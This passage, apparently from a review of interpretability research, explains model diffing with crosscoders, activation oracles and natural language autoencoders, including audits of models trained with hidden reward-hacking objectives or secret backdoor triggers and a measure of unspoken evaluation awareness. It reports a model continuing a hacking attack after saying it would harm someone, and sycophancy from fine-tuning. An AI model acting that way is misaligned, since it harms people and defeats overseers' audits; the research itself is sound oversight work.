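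They also edited single parts. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as a description of the object and added the product for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then usually answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred 90.3% of the time on average.

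An SAE might, however, simply have separate latents for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some pairs of filler and role out of the data when they fitted the formula. In other models, including small networks that manipulate lists of letters, the formula generally still predicted the missing pairs far better than chance. It could not have done that if each pair had its own unrelated direction.

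This is some of the best causal evidence for any internal unit, but McCoy and colleagues had to supply the roles themselves. The roles that worked best were specific to each task, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of the variable x". For requests without a clear structure, like advice about a quarrel, nobody knows what the roles would be. The formula may also include distinctions that the model doesn't use, since the researchers did not look for the simplest formula that works.

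### What a list of features leaves out

Every SAE leaves some of the activation unexplained. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied, increasing the number of latents from 768 to 98,304 reduced the average error from 2.72 to 1.14. With the largest dictionary, replacing the activations with their reconstructions preserved 98% of the layer's contribution to prediction, where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. Setting a whole layer to zero is very damaging, so even a poor reconstruction would score well on this measure. The figure is also an average over ordinary text, and the experiments with artificial activations suggest that the missing part may contain many of the rarer features.

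Even a perfect reconstruction would not explain conduct, because it would show what the model represented at each token, such as "computer security" or "a real person", but not how those representations led to an action. Attribution graphs show some of those connections, but only for one prompt at a time. In the hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 continued an attack after stating that it would harm someone. A list of active features does not explain why the model's representation of harm, if it had one, had so little influence over a long series of steps.

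Finally, analysts have to decide which latents to examine. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, most of them irrelevant to any particular question. Researchers often narrow the list by comparison. They may look for latents that change when a model becomes misaligned, as OpenAI researchers did to find a "toxic persona" latent, or use a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. They had to choose what to contrast before writing the prompts, so the choice of which features to report again depends on human categories like "deception".

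## Is the difference between two models easier to explain than one model?

Model diffing explains only what changed between two models, usually one from before a round of fine-tuning and one from after it. This is less ambitious than explaining everything a model does, where behaviors, tasks, personas, goals and features all leave out a good deal. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compare the method to software review, in which a programmer checking an update reads only the lines that differ from the previous version. They trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and hope that it will make safety reviews easier in the same way.

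The difference between a model before and after fine-tuning is likely to be easier to explain than the whole model. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training, so it probably changes only a small part of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that many worrying behaviors, such as sycophancy and reward hacking, arise during fine-tuning, so that part matters a lot.

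A diff explains the contrast between two models rather than either model alone. Suppose an old model praises 30% of bad poems and its successor praises 45%. The diff has to explain the extra 15 points, but not whatever produces the first 30. The older model now supplies the Q in Miller's question of why P happened rather than Q, as the label list did for a classifier.

### One dictionary for two models

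A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that two models share. The researcher runs the same text through a base model and its chat-tuned version and records the activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, usually at the same layer. One encoder reads both activations and produces a single list of latent activities $f_i$. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from that list:

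$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}} .$$

So latent $i$ has the same activity for both models but can add a different direction to each. Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus an SAE's usual sparsity penalty, which here counts the lengths of both directions:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right).$$

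If only the chat model represents some concept, the latent for it is no help in rebuilding the base model's activation, and training should shrink $d_i^{\text{base}}$ to almost nothing. Researchers can therefore compare the lengths of the two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative norm difference:

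$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

They call a latent "base-only" if this number is below 0.1, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "chat-only" if it is above 0.9. With lengths of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the number is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975$, so the latent is chat-only. With lengths of 2 and 1.9, it is 0.525, so the latent is shared. With lengths of 2 and 1, it is 0.75, so the latent belongs to none of the three groups.

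Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, and between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each. That leaves about 1% of the dictionary to study, but they could not immediately interpret most of it. Comparing the lengths of a latent's vectors in the two models also misses changes in direction. For a few thousand shared latents, the two directions had little in common or even pointed opposite ways, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way.

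### Latents that only look new

Minder and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty can produce a latent with no direction in the base model even when both models have the concept it represents. Such a latent can be mistaken for a concept that fine-tuning introduced.

One fault is "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept, when present, contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. The relative norm difference ought to be 0.85, which is not chat-only. But the crosscoder chooses the base contribution $c$ to minimize

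$$(0.3 - c)^2 + \lambda c ,$$

and the minimum is at $c = 0.3 - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the base contribution disappears altogether while the chat contribution shrinks only to 0.6. The relative norm difference is now 1.

The other fault, "latent decoupling", can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. If both directions have length 1 and the activity is 1, a single shared latent adds a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together add the same penalty, $\lambda(0 + 1) + \lambda(1 + 0) = 2\lambda$, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. If training produces the pair, an analyst will think that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another, although nothing changed. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, with identical directions.

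To detect both faults, they take a latent's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2 .$$

They compute $\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Applying the same calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which fault occurred.

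Minder and colleagues also changed the training. Their BatchTopK crosscoder drops the penalty and keeps only the most active latents, an average of $k$ per token. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short direction to zero, and a redundant pair takes up two of the limited places instead of one. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the check. The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer, but most were genuine. Some were easy to understand, such as one for users stating something false and another for questions about the model's own experiences.

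A causal test supports the correction. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, the top half closed 50% of the gap early in a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, latents with a higher relative norm difference did no better than the rest.

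Even the full dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, and the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much of the behavioral difference. About 40% of the chat-only latents activated mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone did as well as adding the top half of the latents. Much of what chat-tuning changes therefore seems to happen at a few tokens. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active in different places.

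The design that keeps a fixed number of latents replaced one that reports differences that don't exist, but it can miss small, real differences when fine-tuning is narrow. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), shared latents explain so much more of the activations that they take nearly all the places, and latents specific to the fine-tuning rarely get one. The paper proposes adding a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and reserving some latents for it. Model-specific latents are also harder to interpret than others. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these latents tend to be active often and on unrelated things.

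### Models from different families

A new model often has a new architecture, so there may be no earlier version to compare it with. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They first aligned the two models' tokens, because the models divide text differently. They also split the dictionary in advance into latents for Llama, latents for Qwen and latents for both, so that latents exclusive to one model were not used to reconstruct the other's activations.

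One of the latents reserved for Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but adding the latent's direction made it write something like propaganda, and subtracting the direction led to a more truthful answer. A Llama latent had a similar effect for the belief that America is exceptional. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political differences because of earlier research, but in a second comparison they were surprised to find a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Adding enough of it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

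This design sets an exclusive latent's length to exactly zero in the other model, so length can't show whether that model has a counterpart. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and compared the effects of steering both models. The political latents had no working counterpart in Llama. This means that Llama has no single direction with the same effect, though it may still have the concept of agreeing with the Party.

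Most of the exclusive latents did not match any meaningful difference in behavior, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding candidates to investigate. The latents it finds also vary from run to run. Across three random seeds, it found the Party latent every time and the American exceptionalism latent twice.

### Averages on unrelated text

For narrow fine-tuning, researchers may not need a dictionary. Minder, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

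$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n) \right), \qquad j = 1, \ldots, 5 .$$

They then converted each average into a list of related tokens and used the same average to steer the fine-tuned model. They call this the Activation Difference Lens. One test model had learned a preference for cats from training data containing only numbers, and its token list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered a model that had learned false facts about baking and asked it for a joke, it produced something like a cake recipe.

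To measure how informative the averages were, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave them to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. The agent could also send five prompts to the models. The agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the averages did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The result is less encouraging for real audits than those percentages suggest. The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the base model's value. The fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its training data, as expected. In two of three models, it also got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests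 that the trace was a side effect rather than part of a useful skill.

Mixing in unrelated data removed most of the trace. When half the training data was unrelated, the agent's average grade fell below the level that counts as identifying the subject. However, even a small amount of unrelated data also made one model learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat-tuning left little or no trace. Developers train real assistants on varied data, so the method works best on models that researchers built for experiments.

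### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favors

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the scores that the models give to possible next tokens. At each position in a collection of ordinary text, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, then counts how often each token makes the list. The count can pick up a token that went from very unlikely to slightly less unlikely, a change that would never show up in the model's answers. The method worked better than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated data to one part fine-tuning data.

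Kocher and colleagues also tested an open-source copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models. The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the biases, and several were forms of "AI", the theme that connects all the biases. "Chocolate" is a good clue to the bias about recipes. But Kocher and colleagues also counted "math" as a match for the bias toward reassuring users that math can be difficult, which an auditor would be unlikely to guess from the token alone. An auditor could therefore probably work out fewer than a third of the biases from the list.

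The choice of text matters too. The model had learned to mention a color when answering in Spanish, so words for colors appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor using only English text would have missed this.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) scored methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same models. Each model had a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. The score was how high a method ranked a word that names the behavior. The best method, which converts differences in the weights into tokens, put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but every method failed on at least one model. Methods that read ordinary text can find a backdoor only if it leaves a trace in that text. Computing the score requires knowing the right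 word in advance, while a real auditor would have to recognize it in the list.

### Asking a language model what differs

Token lists reveal topics better than behavior. To compare behavior, researchers can give both models the same prompts and have another language model describe how the answers differ. That model may describe differences that don't exist, so *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) tests each description on new answers.

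Pope and colleagues sort prompts into groups by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one statement about how the two models differ. A second language model then scores how well a new answer fits each side of the statement, without being told which model wrote the answer. They keep the statement only if the scores distinguish the two models, using a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

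As a check, they told one copy of a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas and compared it with an uninstructed copy. In every run, at least one surviving statement described the right persona. The statements averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on new answers from the same group of prompts and 0.88 on answers from other groups. Real changes to models were subtler. On the largest set of prompts, 108 of 135 statements survived for a Llama model that had learned from another model's reasoning, with an average AUROC of 0.74. When researchers had edited the model's knowledge of particular facts, about 41 survived, with an average of 0.63.

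Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, judge a statement $s$ by two numbers. A judge compares $n$ pairs of new answers and decides whether the behavior in the statement is stronger in one of them. If it is, the pair counts as a hit when the statement names the right model and as a miss when it doesn't:

$$\text{frequency}(s) = \frac{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(s) = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} .$$

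For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the statement that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 pairs). A single score, such as hits minus misses as a share of all pairs, would hide how reliable this statement is, because a statement that applied to every pair but was right only 51.7% of the time would also score 3.4%.

Kempf and colleagues used these numbers to compare descriptions by a language model with descriptions based on an SAE run on the text of the answers. The two did about equally well. Both methods also revealed an undocumented difference between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with the newer one using tables far more often. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

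Researchers had trained one model to assume that its users were women, and neither approach found this assumption. Both correctly showed that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but this was a side effect. The assumption was never stated in the sampled answers, so their text could not have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have.

### The choice of reference model

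A diff leaves out what the two models have in common. A diff between two of the models that continued the attack in UK AISI's replays might show that one did so more often, but not why both did. Small changes can also add up across releases. If flattery rises by 2 percentage points in each of ten releases, every diff looks harmless, but the last model flatters people 20 percentage points more often than the original.

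The apparent change also depends on which model is used for comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues' method ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to them. When backdoored models were compared with the base model, the method ranked the secret trigger first or second in several of them. But the trigger ranked just as high in control models, which the researchers had trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. The method had detected that the model learned to recognize the trigger, not that the trigger changed its answers. Outside the laboratory, nobody has such a control, because building one requires the training data.

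*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another way to separate the effects of the data from those of the training. Researchers start with an SAE for the base model and retrain it in stages, first changing only the data or only the model, then both, so they can see at which stage a latent changes. This method also requires the fine-tuning data.

### Wording the difference

Whatever method researchers use to find a difference, they still have to describe it, and the same difference can be described in many ways. For the Gemini models, the language model wrote that the newer version uses tables to organize information. The SAE-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw those tables. Both descriptions are correct, but a user would want to know only the first.

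Testing descriptions on new answers does not show which one is right. In the persona experiment, some of the statements that Pope and colleagues kept did not describe the persona they had given the model. Those statements still had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the ones that did. They scored that high mostly because they named a related but vaguer trait. An auditor who didn't know the persona could easily have accepted one of them.

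A description can also contain the right information but make it easy to miss. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used a language model that turns activations into text to describe the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version. Across three fine-tuned models, an AI agent averaged a grade of 2.67 out of 5 with these descriptions and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens. The descriptions usually began with genre and format, such as a "blog-style article tone", and mentioned financial advice only in passing. Because nearly every description opened this way, the agent mistook the format for the main difference and rarely mentioned the harmful advice.

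## Can free-text descriptions replace a fixed list of units?

The language model that described a fine-tuned model's "blog-style article tone" generated that phrase instead of choosing it from a list. A sparse autoencoder can identify only the entries in its dictionary, and a probe can identify only the property it was trained to detect. A language model that reads activations can use whatever words fit, including combinations nobody thought to list, such as "suspects that the user's first language is Russian". If this works, researchers may not need to settle on a vocabulary of units.

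### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues ran a target model on some text, inserted its activations into the oracle's prompt and added a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Some answers came from the target's system prompt. If it told the model to be formal, the researchers knew the right answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" Other answers came from labeled texts. In a third set of exercises, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activation. The training data contained about a million examples in all.

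The oracles could sometimes report things that were not in the text. An oracle was given activations from models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. But oracles are often wrong, and they express no doubt in their answers.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out that an oracle may paraphrase the text around the activation or answer from its own general knowledge. On three tasks where paraphrasing could not help, the released oracles did no better, or barely better, than chance. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, one gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from better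 training data.

Using an oracle still requires categories, because each question contains one. Someone who asks whether the model represents the user as Russian already has that hypothesis, and the oracle may answer yes just because that sounds plausible.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. It uses two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer $V$ receives one activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error,

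$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right].$$

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

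An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began training with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the information a language model would need to continue each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

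In the second stage, which uses no summaries, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable, but nothing in the loss requires a description to be true. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

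### Three tests of the descriptions

The first test asked whether the words in a description correspond to something that affects the output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector,

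$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

With enough steering at the line break, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

A vector built from the word "mouse" might make that word more likely whether or not the model was planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description led to more odd numbers, although neither word names a number. The setting is fragile, and the model's original behavior did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the internal state affects the choice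 but doubt that the experiment shows it is a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a disposition toward certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way.

The second test involved a real problem in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", the only apparent cue in the message. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

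This is a practical success, but it may not have required the NLA. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behavior to two older Claude models, without any NLA output, and asked for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 put the faulty data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The NLA's descriptions may have been more useful for choosing between hypotheses than for thinking of one.

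For the third test, an AI agent audited a version of the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data uncovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

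Agents with the tool still failed at least 85% of the time. It is also hard to tell where the revealing words came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built this NLA from the audited model, so its verbalizer had been trained on the same invented documents about the biases. They think the NLA extracted information from the audited model, but the verbalizer might have supplied some of it from its own training. One result suggests that the activations mattered. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the reward models behind them, although its verbalizer had the same background information.

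### Measuring a suspicion the model doesn't state

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unverbalized evaluation awareness by sampling 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They obtained a description of the activation at each token and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one description did.

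Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Anthropic checked whether its measure of that belief changed as expected under conditions that ought to affect it. The measure was higher on most evaluations than in ordinary use. Anthropic reports 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% on conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Steering Opus 4.6 toward or away from a representation of being tested raised or lowered the measure accordingly. Making prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where Anthropic tried this. These patterns appeared even when the model hardly ever mentioned a test.

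The three checks show that the descriptions track something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief, since a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in much the same way. The grader's examples support their objection. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model could recognize a familiar format without concluding that it is being tested.

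The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If positive descriptions occurred independently, a rate of 26% with 50 tokens would mean that about 0.6% of descriptions were positive. Reading 200 tokens would then raise the rate to

$$1 - (1 - 0.26)^{4} \approx 0.70,$$

with no change in the model. Positive descriptions probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would make the increase smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. In a blackmail scenario it even missed suspicions that the model had stated openly, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

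### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's theme are more reliable. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about details. Claims that recur at neighboring tokens are also more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes in the descriptions and try to confirm them by other means.

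An independent test found more fabrication in smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For each one, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. Some unsupported claims might still be correct about the model, such as claims about the words it expects next. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

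A description can be both wrong and informative. For a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis" and his last name as "Scott Gellell" and then "Ellzell". All are false, but the last two sound like "Grizzell", which may help a reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, both unsupported claims and useful information became more common as reconstruction improved. Longer training therefore can't be relied on to make descriptions more truthful, and may make them less truthful.

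The warm start has a large influence too. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes experiments in which Claude's summaries for a 7-billion-parameter model contained deliberate errors. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping reconstruction. In another version, Claude tried to make every statement false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible at the end of reinforcement learning, down from 21% at the start.

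Free-text descriptions can be non-unique as well as false. Two NLAs for the same model reconstructed its activations about equally well from very different descriptions. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly, even when everything else was false. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which described the last word, still reached a reconstruction score of 0.67.

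### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain why accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true. They imagine a description claiming that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second claim, which is what an auditor wants to know about, could then be false without affecting the score.

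*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the difference, using the reconstructor of one released NLA as the judge. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing (35 cases, standard error 6.7 percentage points). This second result is less damaging than it looks, because the paper treated the NLA's own descriptions as true although they often contain false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims.

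The gap may come from a private code, in which the verbalizer's wording carries information that only its partner can decode. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for such codes by giving the descriptions to an independent reconstructor. Denamganaï found little sign of one, since reconstruction worked nearly as well after another model reworded the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found only small losses after paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French. The words seem to have roughly their ordinary meaning, but training doesn't check whether each statement is correct.

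Lek and colleagues prove that the loss can also fail to reward true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the remaining two still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't change and the description earns no extra reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to help remove noise from a corrupted activation. If the noisy version lies between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, "horizontal" now improves the guess by shifting it toward $(1,0)$. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims.

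A more direct remedy is to reward true statements. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) added a language-model judge that rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized false ones. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the claims substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague claims are less likely to be false. The judge can check only claims about the text, so it would not penalize a false account of the model's motives.

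### Do the descriptions add anything?

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so a good description may contain only what a reader could have worked out from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, earlier methods of this kind gave no information beyond what the verbalizer could get from the target's input.

Bazzani and Mossing found a case where NLAs did better. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. It evidently represented these facts but didn't use them when answering from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the advantage may disappear for an auditor with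 a stronger model.

Predicting behavior is harder. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected behaviors from ordinary conversations and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made the error in one of 30. They then gave an AI agent the original transcript and asked it whether a proposed edit would change the behavior. Access to NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs did not improve the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone.

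The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. This may explain why NLAs helped with the hidden-objective model and not here. A planted motive can appear in a description as something foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt, so the agent has to work out which of many details matters.

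### Combining the descriptions

Even a true description covers only one activation, at one layer and one token, so it is a local explanation. A global explanation would have to combine many such descriptions, and cost limits the number researchers can collect. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that about the practical limit for a complete reading.

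Researchers can read fewer tokens, but they have to choose which ones. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ranks positions by signals from inside the model, such as how much its attention heads disagree. But a position that is informative about one question can be useless for another. In the hidden-objective audit, the most useful descriptions came from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That marker might be a poor place to look for signs of a false statement later in the reply.

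Another option is to average the activations of several tokens and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing tested windows of different widths. For models hiding a secret word, wider windows made the word harder to recover, because it appeared mainly in descriptions of tokens at the start of the reply. For invented facts, wider windows helped until they extended beyond the invented passage. No single width suited both cases, so an analyst needs some idea of what to look for before choosing one.

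The descriptions then have to become a general statement about the model. The measure of evaluation awareness shows what this involves. Let $z_{x,t}$ be the description at token $t$ of transcript $x$, and $T(x)$ the tokens sampled from it. For $N$ transcripts, the reported rate is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max_{t \in T(x)} g(z_{x,t}),$$

where $g$ is 1 if the grader finds that a description refers to a test and 0 if not. The function $g$ does the same job as the judge of a behavior, except that it reads descriptions of activations instead of the model's answers. Someone must define the category first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this difficult, mainly because the grader had to separate references to a test from descriptions of a task's format or subject. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, which shows that it applied their definition well,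 not that the definition was the only reasonable one.

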